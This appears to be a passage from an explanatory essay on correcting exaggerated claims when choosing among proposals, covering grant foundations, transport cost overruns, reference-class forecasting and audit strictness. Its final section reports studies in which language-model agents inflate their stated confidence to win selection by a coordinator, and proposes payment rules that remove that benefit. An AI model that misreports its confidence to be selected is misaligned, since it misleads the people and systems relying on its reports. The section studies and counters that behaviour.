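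The correction for a new claim has two steps. The first subtracts the average gap between a project's claimed and actual value. The second moves the result part of the way towards the value of a typical project. This second step is necessary because a very high claim usually comes from both a good project and an unusually large gap, and subtracting the average gap removes only part of the exaggeration.

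Suppose the foundation has checked a random sample of past applicants, including losers. Their projects were worth 50 on average and their claims were 10 points too high on average, and both values and gaps had a standard deviation of 10. If values and gaps follow normal distributions and are unrelated to each other, Bayes' rule, which combines earlier knowledge with new evidence, gives

estimate = typical value + k × (claim − average gap − typical value),

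k = variance of values ÷ (variance of values + variance of gaps).

Here k is 100/(100 + 100), or one half. If the winning claim is 90, subtracting the average gap leaves 80, which is 30 points above a typical project. The foundation keeps half that lead and expects a value of 65. The true value has a standard deviation of about 7 points around this estimate, so it will be between 51 and 79 about 95% of the time.

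The more the gaps vary, the less a high claim means:

| Standard deviation of the gaps | k | Expected value after a claim of 90 | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.8 | 74 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 65 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 56 | 8.9 |

The foundation doesn't have to subtract anything extra when there are many applicants. More applicants tend to produce a higher winning claim, and the formula already subtracts more from a higher claim.

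Smith and Winkler proposed this kind of correction as the remedy for the optimizer's curse. They would apply it to every option before choosing, because it can change the ranking when some estimates are more reliable than others. A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with boxes of gold coins. One box is correctly labelled as holding 50 coins. Nine other boxes have labels with large random errors, and the highest of these labels is 60. All nine hold 45 coins, so the box labelled 50 is the best choice.

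The correction also depends on knowing what a typical project is worth. If the foundation wrongly estimated that value at 60 instead of 50, it would expect the winning project to be worth 70 instead of 65.

### When only winners have a record

A foundation that checks only winners will see larger gaps between claim and worth than the average across all applicants. With ten applicants in the example, the winning claim averages about 82 and the winner's project is worth about 61, so the gap is 21 points for winners, compared with 10 for all applicants. If the foundation subtracted 21 from a claim of 90 and then halved the remaining lead, it would correct for selection twice and expect 60 instead of 65.

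It can avoid this by fitting a straight line to past winners' claims and true values. In the example, the line is

value = 20 + claim/2,

which again gives 65 for a claim of 90. If the foundation chose its winners by their claims alone, the line is the same for winners as for everyone else. But winners' claims are all fairly high, which makes the slope hard to estimate. With 25 past winners, the estimated slope could easily be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. With 25 applicants chosen at random, the range would be about 0.3 to 0.7. A few checks on losers are therefore worth paying for.

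### What a uniform discount leaves unchanged

If the foundation applies the same formula to everyone, the highest claim still gives the highest estimate. An applicant who adds a point to a claim overtakes the same rivals as without the formula, so the incentive to exaggerate is the same. If a weak flat penalty has led everyone to claim 100, the record will correctly show that projects with that claim are worth 50 on average. The foundation can then budget accurately, but it can't use the claims to choose between projects.

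A discount does affect the choice between the winner and the default. Suppose the foundation can renew last year's grant, which is worth 62. If the foundation took claims at face value, any claim above 62 would beat the renewal. With the formula, a claim has to exceed 84. An honest applicant who claims 80 for a project worth 80 loses to the renewal, because the foundation estimates that the project is worth only 60.

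Applicants who foresee the discount may try to offset it by exaggerating more. This gains them nothing if they compete only with one another, since the discount applies to their rivals too, but it can help them beat a default. Suppose Bo is the only applicant and the expected penalty is $2,000 per point of exaggeration, as in an earlier example. He will exaggerate by up to 50 points to win $100,000, so he will claim just over 84 whenever his project is worth more than 34. Projects behind such claims are now worth about 51 on average, instead of the 62 that the old record suggests.

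The foundation can do better by working out how much Bo is willing to exaggerate. If he will exaggerate by up to 50 points and the renewal is worth 62, the foundation can require a claim of 112, and Bo will apply only if his project is worth more than 62. This works only if the scale goes that high and the foundation knows what the prize is worth to Bo. If exaggeration carried no penalty, he could make whatever claim the foundation required.

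### Discounts that depend on the proposer's record

A discount can discourage exaggeration if it depends on what the same person claimed before. Suppose some of the variation in gaps comes from lasting differences between applicants, with a standard deviation of 6, and the rest is new each time, with a standard deviation of 8. Together these give the earlier standard deviation of 10. The foundation can then estimate a personal average gap for each applicant, giving more weight to a longer record. These are its estimates for four applicants who all claim 90:

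| Applicant's record | Gap the foundation expects | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 65 |
| One checked claim, 30 points too high | 17 | 62 |
| Many checked claims, 10 points too high on average | 10 | 68 |
| Many checked claims, accurate on average | 0 | 74 |

After one check, each extra point of exaggeration lowers the estimate of the applicant's next project by about a fifth of a point. This acts as a delayed penalty, so the foundation doesn't need the power to fine anyone. It has no effect on people who won't apply again, and an honest applicant who was unlucky gets the same discount as one who exaggerated.

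Newcomers are at a disadvantage even though the foundation assumes that they exaggerate no more than the average applicant. It knows less about them, so it moves their claims further towards the typical value. An applicant with a long, accurate record would beat a newcomer's claim of 90 by claiming only 80. The foundation could help newcomers by checking their claims before the award or by offering them small grants first, although an applicant might be accurate about small grants in order to exaggerate about a large one later.

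### Cost overruns in transport

Anyone deciding whether to punish proposers needs to know why past claims were too high, which can be hard to determine even from a large record. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about the reasons in public transport projects, where a low cost forecast or a high traffic forecast helps a project win approval.

*Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the final costs of 258 projects, worth $90 billion, with the estimates available when governments or investors decided to build. Costs exceeded the estimate in 86% of the projects, by an average of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels and 20% for roads. Flyvbjerg and other co-authors later found that passenger numbers were also far below forecast on many rail projects, by at least 70% in a quarter of them.

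Flyvbjerg and colleagues concluded that lying best explained the overruns. They argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of zero and shrink as methods improve, but the overruns were no smaller than they had been 70 years earlier. They rejected optimism as the main cause because experienced forecasters should have learned from their mistakes. They also cited interviews by Martin Wachs, in which American planners, engineers and economists said they had had to "cook" forecasts to get projects started. They did not regard any of this as final proof.

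Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that the first part of the argument is wrong, because the optimizer's curse makes even honest forecasts too favourable for the projects that governments choose. To estimate how large this effect could be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the recorded costs and benefits as true, added random errors, and selected the 100 projects with the highest apparent benefit-cost ratios. Errors with a standard deviation of 30% produced average cost overruns of about 15%, and errors of 50% produced overruns of about 30%. When they selected only one project in ten from a larger pool, errors of 40% produced overruns of almost 40%. Average overruns in 21 earlier studies ranged from zero to 50%, so selection alone could account for most of them.

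Eliasson and Fosgerau say that they have refuted Flyvbjerg's argument but not his conclusion that promoters lie. To show that selection could cause overruns, they assumed the size of the forecasting errors instead of measuring it. If forecasting had improved over 70 years, errors should have become smaller, and so should the overruns that selection causes. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no decline in overruns, which counts somewhat against selection as the full explanation, unless projects became harder to forecast or competition became tougher. However, they had decision dates for only 111 projects, so they could have missed a modest trend.

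Flyvbjerg and his co-authors rejected optimism as an explanation in 2002, but some of his recent work treats it as the main cause. He and Bester also later gave a behavioural explanation for the overruns and benefit shortfalls in a larger dataset.

### Data that could separate lying from selection

Records of completed projects can look identical under the two explanations. Suppose ten honest applicants make errors with a standard deviation of 10, and their projects' values vary by the same amount. The winning claim will be 11 points too high on average. It will also be 11 points too high if the applicants make no errors but all add 11 points. The difference shows only in the losing claims, which are about 1 point too low on average in the honest case and 11 points too high in the dishonest case.

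Osland and Strand (2010), in *The Politics and Institutions of Project Approval*, make the same point about transport. Flyvbjerg had argued that governments build the most misrepresented projects, but he had no data on the projects that lost. Planners in Norway and many other countries have to prepare forecasts for several alternatives, so forecasts for the losing projects often exist. An unbuilt road has no final cost to observe, but an independent team could estimate the costs of built and unbuilt roads by the same method and compare the estimates with the original forecasts.

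Eliasson and Fosgerau suggest a test that uses only completed projects. If selection causes the bias, and forecasting errors add to the true value, forecasts should be less inflated for projects that turn out better. But lying can produce the same pattern. For instance, when only winners face a proportional penalty, applicants with the worst projects exaggerate most.

The Norwegian evidence that Osland and Strand collected gives little support to the idea that misrepresentation wins approval. Of eight road projects in a follow-up, five cost less than forecast and seven brought larger benefits than forecast. Other studies found that Norwegian politicians gave little weight to benefit-cost ratios and cared more about local interests and dividing money fairly between regions. If forecasts hardly affect decisions, promoters have little reason to lie, but selection also can't bias the results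 much. Eight projects are too few to support a firm conclusion, and Osland and Strand accept that misrepresentation happens in some cases.

Eliasson (2024), in *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, followed projects in Sweden's national plans from 2010 to 2022. Estimated costs rose by almost 60% on average from when a project first appeared in the plan to when it was ready to start. Among 276 projects finished between 2004 and 2022, the final cost was only 4% above the estimate at the go-ahead. The size of an overrun therefore depends heavily on the estimate used. The early estimate is arguably the one that matters, because Sweden rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan.

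Most of the increase came from a minority of projects. Half of all the projects rose by 20% or less before they were ready to start, and the most common change was close to zero. Eliasson, who also works for the Swedish Transport Administration, suggests that early estimates describe the most likely cost, not the average. Such estimates will be too low on average, even if forecasters are honest and there is no selection, because a few projects become much more expensive.

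Eliasson also argues that the Transport Administration has no particular reason to understate costs, since its budget doesn't depend on the estimates for individual projects. Local promoters do have a reason, and the government sometimes orders the agency to include a project before anyone has assessed it in detail. He doubts that researchers can ever fully separate optimism, lying and selection. For all three, he recommends investigating more projects than the budget can fund and cancelling those that turn out to be poor value.

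### Forecasting from similar projects

Reference-class forecasting applies a discount of this kind to large projects. The forecaster chooses a group of similar completed projects, works out how far their costs exceeded the estimates, and raises the new estimate until the risk of an overrun is one the funder will accept. For rail, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, cite an increase of 40% for an even chance of staying within budget and 68% for a 10% risk of an overrun. A railway estimated at $1 billion would then need a budget of $1.4 billion or $1.68 billion.

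Adding the same percentage to every railway's cost estimate doesn't change which railway looks best, but adding different percentages for railways and roads can change the choice between them. If the estimates are $100 million for a railway and $110 million for a road, the railway looks cheaper. Adding the average overruns that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found raises the estimates to $145 million for the railway and $132 million for the road.

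Britain made the method compulsory for large transport projects in 2003. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, Park (2021) found an average overrun of 5% in 39 projects approved after that, compared with 38% in an earlier government review of 50 projects. About 62% of the later projects stayed within budget, above the government's target of 50%. In the United States, which did not use the method, 53% of 68 projects stayed within budget, against a target of 70%.

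These figures don't show that projects became cheaper. If a project budgeted at 100 costs 138, raising the budget to 131 reduces the overrun from 38% to 5% without saving any money. Individual forecasts also remained unreliable, with the later British projects ranging from 58% under budget to 176% over.

Park's results suggest that planners did not fully offset a discount they could foresee. If they had lowered their own estimates by as much as the government added, overruns would have stayed near 38%. The comparison is imperfect, because the earlier review covered many kinds of public project and Park could include only completed ones. Planners might learn to offset the whole discount later, which is a good reason to keep collecting data. The UK government's *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals* (2020) revised the evidence sixteen years after the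 original guidance.

Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found that most comparisons favour the method over conventional forecasts. But it did not improve the estimates in a long study of one very large Danish project. In Iceland, existing road forecasts were already so accurate that the method could improve them only slightly. A study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank found that the method would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

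The discount depends heavily on which similar projects are used to calculate it. A broad group, such as all roads, provides plenty of data but mixes very different cases, while a narrow one may contain too few projects to give a reliable average. Someone independent should choose the group, because a promoter who can influence the choice has another way to make a project look good. A larger budget can tempt managers to spend the extra money, and Cantarelli and colleagues cite advice to make that money hard to access until a real problem arises.

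Flyvbjerg and Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist whose work inspired the method, disagreed about whether it could correct deliberate misrepresentation. According to Park, Flyvbjerg thought it had little potential where politics was the main problem. Kahneman thought it would work if an independent body applied it, because it relies on past results instead of the promoter's judgment.

Kahneman's argument is strongest when the forecaster ignores the promoter's figure, for example by multiplying the length of a planned railway by the average cost per mile of past ones. The promoter can't offset that by submitting a lower estimate, but the forecaster also loses whatever the promoter knows about the route. Bordley, whose work Cantarelli and colleagues describe, used the record of similar projects as the starting point for Bayes' rule and then updated it with a forecast for the particular project.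 In simulations, the combination had smaller errors than either forecast alone. In the grant example, k sets the balance between the record and the applicant's claim. With k at one half, each extra point an applicant claims raises the foundation's estimate by half a point, whether that point is exaggeration or real value.

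## When stricter checking lowers the quality of proposals

In the examples so far, each project had a fixed value before anyone made a claim, so a more accurate check could only help the foundation choose. But applicants decide how much work to put into a project before they apply. Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2017), in *Competing for Capital*, argue that accurate checks can reduce applicants' incentive to do that work. A principal may then be better off letting proposers exaggerate, even if checks cost her nothing.

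### Two applicants who invest before they apply

Suppose a project is worth 100 points to the foundation if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Ada and Bo each decide how much to invest in their project, and the foundation can see what they chose. A success probability of q costs q² × $50,000, so a 50% chance costs $12,500 and certain success costs $50,000. Each then learns privately whether their project succeeded and reports to the foundation. The winner gets $100,000 whether or not their project succeeded.

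If full checks keep the reports truthful, the foundation prefers a success to a failure and tosses a coin when the results match. Each percentage point Ada adds to her chance of success raises her chance of winning by half a point, whatever Bo does, because her success turns a coin toss into a win if his project fails and a loss into a coin toss if it succeeds. That half point is worth $500, which is what an extra point of success costs once she has reached 50%, so she and Bo both stop there. At least one project succeeds 75% of the time, so the foundation expects 75 points. The result is the same if the foundation checks only the winner, as long as the penalty is large enough to keep both of them honest.

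Now suppose the foundation checks nothing. Anyone whose project fails will report a success, so the foundation ignores the reports and funds whoever invested more. If both proposers have invested enough for a 60% chance of success, either can guarantee itself the funding by raising its chance to 61%, and the same holds at every level below 100%. Both therefore invest until success is certain, and the foundation expects 100 points.

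The applicants pay for this improvement. Each spends $50,000 for an even chance of winning $100,000 and so has an expected gain of zero, compared with $37,500 under full checks. If applying cost any more, one applicant might not apply, and the other would have no competitor to outdo.

### Choosing how far to be believed

In the full model, each proposer chooses how credible its report will be by hiring an auditor after investing but before learning the result. The principal can see how strict the auditor is. A successful project always gets a good report. A failed one gets a good report with probability θ, which is zero for a perfectly strict auditor and one for an auditor who passes everything. Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2014) suggest in an earlier version of the paper, *Financial Exaggeration and the Allocation of Capital*, that θ could also describe how little effort a proposer puts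 into looking for faults, so exaggeration in this sense need not involve a deliberate lie.

A proposer gets a good report with probability r = q + θ(1 − q), and the principal then believes that the project has succeeded with probability q/r. For a project with a 30% chance of success, the choice looks like this:

| Failed projects that the auditor passes | Chance of a good report | Principal's confidence in a good report |
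|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% |
| Half | 65% | 46% |
| All | 100% | 30% |

A lenient auditor produces more favorable reports, but each one is less convincing. Suppose Bo's auditor is perfectly strict. Ada's choice of auditor then matters only if both projects have the same result. If both failed, a lenient auditor can win her a grant that would otherwise be decided by a coin toss. If both succeeded, she loses the grant to Bo, whose report the foundation trusts more, instead of having an even chance. Leniency therefore helps her only if two failures are more likely than two successes, which is true when the two chances of success add up to less than 100%. Otherwise, both choose strict auditors without being forced to.

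When the chances add up to less than 100%, no predictable choice is stable. If Ada knew how lenient Bo's auditor was, she could hire one who was slightly stricter, and her good report would beat his. So each chooses an auditor's strictness at random within a range. On average, a proposer's chance of winning is their own q divided by the sum of both proposers' q.

This rewards investment more than truthful reports do. If both have a 20% chance of success and Ada raises hers to 30%, her chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%. Under full checks it would rise only to 55%. The table gives each applicant's average chance of success, followed by the foundation's expected points, for three different costs of making success certain:

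| Cost of certain success | Full checks | Applicants choose their credibility | Worthless reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 13%, 23 points | 25%, 40 points | 47%, 57 points |
| $100,000 | 25%, 44 points | 35%, 56 points | 67%, 80 points |
| $50,000 | 50%, 75 points | 50%, 75 points | 100%, 100 points |

In the second row, applicants invest more when they choose their own credibility, and the extra investment gains the foundation about 14 points. Exaggeration sometimes leads it to fund the wrong project, but this loses it only about 2 points. In the last row, the applicants choose to be truthful, so the foundation gains only if reports are worthless.

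The foundation has to announce its policy before applicants invest, and they have to believe it. In the second row, a surprise check of both projects would raise the average with worthless reports from 80 to 89. But if applicants expected the check, they would invest as they do under full checks, and the foundation would get 44. The foundation is therefore tempted to make checks it had promised to skip, the reverse of its earlier temptation. If applicants have already finished their work when the foundation sets its policy, looser checks only give it less information. Boleslavsky and Cotton (2012) prove the equivalent result in *Grade Inflation and Education Quality* for employers choosing between graduates of two schools whose quality is fixed.

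### Unequal applicants and scarce grants

When one proposer can invest more cheaply than the other, the stronger one exaggerates more. Suppose Ada's project has a 40% chance of success and Bo's has 20%, and each wants the foundation to be 50% confident after a good report. Ada's auditor can pass two thirds of failures, but Bo's can pass only a quarter, because the foundation started out less confident in his project. In equilibrium, Ada hires an auditor who passes everything a third of the time, while Bo never does.

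Exaggeration can still encourage the weaker proposer. If certain success would cost Ada $100,000 and Bo $200,000, under full checks they invest enough to have a 25% and a 12.5% chance of success, respectively. When they choose their own credibility, their chances rise to 35% and 25%, and the foundation's average rises from 34 points to 47.

A larger gap between Ada's and Bo's costs removes the benefit of worthless reports. Ada then only has to invest slightly more than Bo can afford, so neither does much work. In this example, worthless reports become worse than full checks once Bo's costs are about six times Ada's. If his costs are twenty times hers, the foundation gets 15 points with worthless reports and 26 with full checks.

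Boleslavsky and colleagues also consider a very large number of proposers with different abilities. If those abilities are evenly spread and the principal can fund fewer than half of the proposers, every proposer reports truthfully even when exaggeration is allowed. More projects would succeed than the principal can fund, so a proposer whose report leaves any doubt about success isn't funded. Every funded project succeeds, and looser checks can't improve on that.

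If the funder funds 60% of projects, full checks do badly because some failed projects also get funded, which weakens the reason to invest. Only 46% of funded projects succeed, compared with 89% when proposers can choose how credible their reports are. In that case, the strongest proposers invest heavily and provide worthless reports, while weaker ones invest less and compensate by choosing stricter auditors. Boleslavsky and colleagues compare this to hedge funds, which attract skilled managers and disclose less than mutual funds. The comparison fits the model, but hedge funds may have other reasons for secrecy, such as protecting their trading strategies.

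Many grant programmes fund far fewer than half of their applicants. For them, this version of the model gives no reason to loosen checks.

### When the principal can't see the work

The argument depends most on whether the principal can see how much proposers have invested. If she can't, proposers have no reason to invest when their reports are worthless. In the first example, the foundation would then get nothing without checks, instead of 100 points. Full checks would still give it 75, because truthful results let it reward work that nobody saw. If it must choose between full checks and none, it should drop them only if it is more than 75% sure that it can see the work. That threshold falls to about 55% when certain success costs $100,000.

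*Bayesian Persuasion and Moral Hazard* (Boleslavsky and Kim, 2018) gives an example of a student whose effort employers can't see. A student who works has a 30% chance of becoming skilled, and one who doesn't work has none. The burden of working is a fifth of the value of a job. If the school gives good grades to more than a third of unskilled students, the student won't work. Boleslavsky and Kim show that when only two results are possible, fully informative reports produce the most hidden effort.

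Some evidence of this comes from schools. Piedmont Exedra's *There are 2 types of grade inflation* describes research by the economist Jeffrey Denning and colleagues, who found that students with lenient graders learn slightly less and later earn slightly less. These students weren't competing for a single prize, so the finding is better evidence for the point about hidden effort than for the whole model.

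Less scrutiny can increase hidden effort too. *Competitive prizes* models a principal who measures workers' output on a few randomly chosen days and rewards the most productive. The prize needed to get everyone to work as hard as possible is smallest when the sample is small, probably because a small sample gives weaker workers a better chance of winning. But the principal measures real output, so the result doesn't support accepting false reports.

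A foundation can use past competitions to test whether it can observe the work that makes projects succeed. Reviewers could rank old applications by their staff, spending and prototypes, without seeing the claimed results. If applicants differed clearly in these respects but the rankings didn't predict which projects succeeded, the foundation should keep checking results. Boleslavsky and colleagues expect their argument to hold even if the principal observes effort imperfectly, as long as her information is precise enough.

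### When proposers fake the work

Proposers may also lie about how much they have invested. If they could lie freely, Ada and Bo would both claim to have invested the maximum but invest nothing.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) studied a Chinese programme that taxed firms at 15% if they spent more than a set share of their revenue on research and development (*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*). The standard rate was 33% before 2008 and 25% afterwards. Firms did more real research, but Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of the research spending they reported was relabelled from other spending. Many firms reported spending just above the required share, and their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at that threshold.

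The foundation can look for the same pattern. If many applicants have spent just enough to impress it, and their other costs are unusually low, some have probably relabelled their expenses. It can also inspect the winner's invoices and payroll. The threshold V/(V + L) applies to false claims about investment as well as value, so a foundation that stops checking results may still need a budget for checking spending. Spending may be easier to check than results, because the money has already been spent, while results may take years to appear. Chen and colleagues find that concentrating audits on fewer firms makes relabelling more costly, which favours checking only winners.

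### When proposers can change their reports

The version in which applicants choose their own credibility also requires them to keep the auditor they chose. If Ada can replace a strict auditor after her project fails, or hide the report, the foundation has no reason to trust a favorable report. Boleslavsky and Cotton show that the same happens when employers can't see how leniently a school grades. The foundation can ask when the applicant hired the auditor, and whether the contract lets the applicant end the audit early or withhold the report.

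If applicants can't commit themselves in this way, reports become worthless, but this alone isn't a reason to check more. When applicants are similar and the foundation can see their investment, worthless reports raise its average, for example from 56 to 80 points in the second row of the table. If it can't see their investment, it needs to check the results.

### Rewarding success directly

A foundation that is unsure about these conditions could pay the prize only if the project succeeds. An applicant whose project has failed then gains nothing by lying. When guaranteeing success costs $100,000, both applicants invest enough for a 40% chance of success, and the foundation averages 64 points. This is less than the 80 points it could get when reports are worthless but investment is visible, although paying only for success works even if the foundation can't see the investment. The foundation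 has to check only the winner's result, but applicants who need the prize money to carry out the project can't wait until it succeeds to be paid.

It could also use a pass mark instead of publishing exact results. *Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (2024) finds that a minimum standard can motivate some people more than full disclosure does, because they invest more to distinguish themselves from those who fall below it. A pass mark reduces what the principal learns without making any report false.

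Stricter checks can also distort investment when nobody is competing for a prize. Terry, Whited and Zakolyukina (2022), in *Information versus Investment*, model company managers who want to meet short-term profit targets. If managers can't misreport profits, they may cut research or advertising to meet the targets. Terry and colleagues fitted the model to data on American companies and estimated that ending misreporting completely would reduce the average firm's value by 5.7%. They still found that the best level of regulation for society was stricter than their estimate of the level in force.

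## Choosing among language-model agents by their reported confidence

Some computer systems choose between proposals much as the foundation does. Several agents (programs built on language models) answer the same question, and each reports how likely its answer is to be right. A coordinator then uses only the answers with the highest reported confidence. The coordinator is the principal, the agents are the proposers, and a reported confidence of 0.8 is a claim that an answer has an 80% chance of being right.

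### Overconfidence without a motive

These reports can mislead the coordinator even when agents have nothing to gain. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) built a system that splits a question into parts and asks several models how confident they are of handling each one. It subtracts a little from each confidence figure for cost and gives the part to the model with the highest result. The system doesn't mention any reward when it asks for these figures, but the models were still overconfident, some much more than others. For Qwen3-14B, stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by 0.36 on average.

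The system therefore often chose the wrong model. On four of five tests, picking the highest raw confidence gave worse results than using a single model for everything:

| Test | One model alone | Highest raw confidence | Highest corrected confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
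| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The correction in the last column uses records of how often earlier answers at each confidence level were right, much as the foundation bases its discount on past claims. It helps because the models were overconfident by different amounts. But the records come from models that gained nothing by exaggerating, so they may be a poor guide once models benefit from being selected.

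### When confidence decides selection

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents that searched for web documents to answer 200 queries. Two agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on the smaller Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A coordinator used documents only from the two agents that reported the highest confidence.

The researchers fixed each agent's answer, evidence and initial confidence, then asked it for a final confidence figure under different rules. Since only the rule changed, a higher figure couldn't come from a better answer. They compared the results with a neutral request to report again:

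| Rule for the final report | Average rise in confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing depends on it | 0 (baseline) | 0% |
| The two highest reports win a benefit | 0.218 | 95.8% |
| The same benefit, plus a score for accuracy | 0.070 | 51.6% |

The last column counts only agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection. When confidence alone decided who won, nearly all of them raised their reported confidence above the cutoff, although only two agents could be selected. The accuracy score reduced the average increase by about two thirds, but half of these agents still crossed the cutoff.

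Reported confidence also varies for reasons unrelated to incentives. Even after the neutral request, reports differed from the initial ones by 0.185 on average.

### Why an accuracy score fails near the cutoff

Checking an agent's answer shows whether the answer was right, but not how confident the agent should have been. An honest agent that reports 0.9 confidence will be wrong one time in ten, so the coordinator can't treat every wrong answer as a lie and impose a flat penalty.

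An accuracy score avoids this problem by rewarding honesty on average. Zhou and colleagues used a version of the Brier score,

1 − (report − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An agent that believes its answer has a 60% chance of being right expects a score of 0.76 if it reports 0.60. If it reports 0.66, it expects 0.7564. The loss is the square of the exaggeration, here 0.06² or 0.0036. With no other payment at stake, honesty is the best choice.

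Selection changes this. If the cutoff is 0.65, reporting 0.66 wins the whole benefit of being selected and costs the agent only 0.0036. In general, if selection is worth b, the score has weight η and the agent must exaggerate by d to be selected, lying pays when

b > ηd².

Increasing the weight helps only up to a point. The weight must be at least 100 times the benefit of selection to deter an exaggeration of 0.1, and at least 10,000 times to deter one of 0.01. However large the weight is, some agent may be close enough to the cutoff to gain by exaggerating.

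In the web-search experiment, the benefit and the weight were both 1, so an agent gained from almost any lie that got it selected. The agents exaggerated less than this incentive allowed. In another experiment, agents received a table of the expected payoff from each possible report, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff under the same rule. Agents may exploit a flawed rule more when they understand it better.

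### Removing the benefit of lying

Zhou and colleagues propose a payment rule that makes an honest report the best choice whatever the other agents report. It works in five steps:

1. The coordinator sets the chance of a check before it sees any reports.
2. The agents report their confidence, and the coordinator selects the highest.
3. The coordinator deducts from each selected agent's payment exactly what selection is worth to that agent.
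4. It charges each selected agent for the harm to the others. The charge is what the others' answers would have been worth if that agent had been absent, minus what they are worth now, both judged by the others' own reports.
5. It checks answers at random, whether or not it selected them. Each checked agent receives an accuracy score, and a selected agent with a right answer also receives the value of that answer. The coordinator divides these payments by the chance of a check, so that rarer checks don't change the average payment.

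Suppose there is one place, and a right answer in it is worth 1. An agent thinks its answer is 60% likely to be right, and its only rival reports 0.70. If the agent reports 0.71, it takes the place, but the coordinator deducts 0.70 for displacing the rival. The agent expects only 0.60 from its own answer, so it expects to lose 0.10. The exaggeration also lowers its expected score by 0.012, for a total expected loss of about 0.112.

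Compensated proper scoring, a simpler rule that Boutilier proposed in 2011, keeps only the accuracy score and the deduction for the benefit of selection. It also makes honesty the best choice, but the same lie lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.012. An agent that slightly miscalculates its payoffs is therefore more likely to take another agent's place under the simpler rule.

Without random checks of unselected answers, an agent's report would affect whether it was scored. Suppose the coordinator used the simpler rule but scored only the agents it selected. The Brier score above is never negative, so agents would exaggerate their confidence to be selected and receive a score. If the coordinator subtracted 1 from every score, no score would be positive, and agents would understate their confidence to avoid being scored.

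Checking losers as well as winners need not take more work than checking only winners. If the coordinator has a 30% chance of checking each of the six agents, the usual rate in these experiments, it makes 1.8 checks per query on average, compared with two if it always checks both winners. It can check losers because all six agents have already produced their answers. The foundation can likewise check losers' claims about work they have already done, but not their promises about future results, since most rejected projects never go ahead.

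### Results with a table of payoffs

Zhou and colleagues tested both rules with agents that could consult a table listing the expected payoff of every report they could make. The table didn't mark the best report, and each agent still chose its own report.

| Rule | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents that crossed the cutoff | Queries with the same selection as honest reports |
|---|---|---|---|
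| Accuracy score only | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Score, with the benefit cancelled | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Full rule, with the charge for harm to others | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Cancelling the benefit of selection accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The full rule let slightly fewer agents cross the cutoff, but the simpler rule reproduced the honest selection, including the order of the two winners, more often, by a statistically significant 7 percentage points.

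However, the table made the agents' task much easier, because under both remedies an agent only had to find the highest number in it. Zhou and colleagues tested the accuracy score alone without the table, but they didn't test either remedy without it, so their results don't show that agents would work out for themselves that honest reporting is in their interest.

Errors in the payoffs affected the full rule less than the simpler one. In simulations, a program chose the best report for each agent. With exact payoffs, both rules led to honest reports and the right selection every time. With random errors in the payoffs, the selection changed in 18.6% of cases under the simpler rule and 11.2% under the full one.

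The full rule also works better when the coordinator misjudges the value of selection. With a 5% error, it produced the honest selection 46.5% of the time, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule. Neither figure is good, and a real coordinator could easily be wrong by more than 5% about the value of future work or influence.

A second set of simulations used 50 database faults. Six specialist agents diagnosed each one, and the coordinator passed on the two diagnoses with the highest confidence. This selection met the task's success criterion 62.7% of the time with only an accuracy score and 90.7% of the time under the full rule.

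More accurate agents would still need such a rule. DeepSeek's initial confidence was the most accurate of the three models', but in the web-search simulations that used only an accuracy score, the program exaggerated it the most, by 0.67 on average compared with about 0.2 for the two Qwen models. Zhou and colleagues caution that this difference partly reflects how far each agent started from the cutoff.

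More accurate confidence reports can even lead to a worse choice. When the agents first revised their confidence together, their average squared error fell from 0.414 to 0.198, but the quality of the documents the coordinator selected, on a scale from 0 to 1, also fell, from 0.453 to 0.364. The revised figures were less useful for telling good answers from bad ones.

### Rarer checks and larger payments

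The coordinator can check less often without changing the average incentive if it makes each payment after a check larger. Suppose an agent would receive 1 for certain if the coordinator checked every answer. With a 10% chance of a check, the agent receives 10 if checked and nothing otherwise. The average is still 1, but the variance rises from 0 to 9.

Payments in the experiments varied even when the coordinator checked every agent, because some answers were right and others wrong. Lowering the chance of a check to 10% raised the variance of payments to 15.4 times its level under full checking in the web-search task and 30.1 times in the database task. At that rate, the coordinator checked none of the six agents in more than half of the cases.

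The proof that agents report honestly assumes that they care only about their average payoff in the current round. But an agent's owner might care about a large loss, just as an applicant might fear a large fine. The coordinator also needs a budget for the payments, and the rule doesn't prevent agents from colluding or inventing better-looking answers before they report.

### Checks that depend on the report

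A claim can also be too low if a high claim attracts a check but brings no benefit. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a single model that rates how much each part of a question, or factor, influenced its answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. To check a factor, the researchers change it three times and count how often the answer changes.

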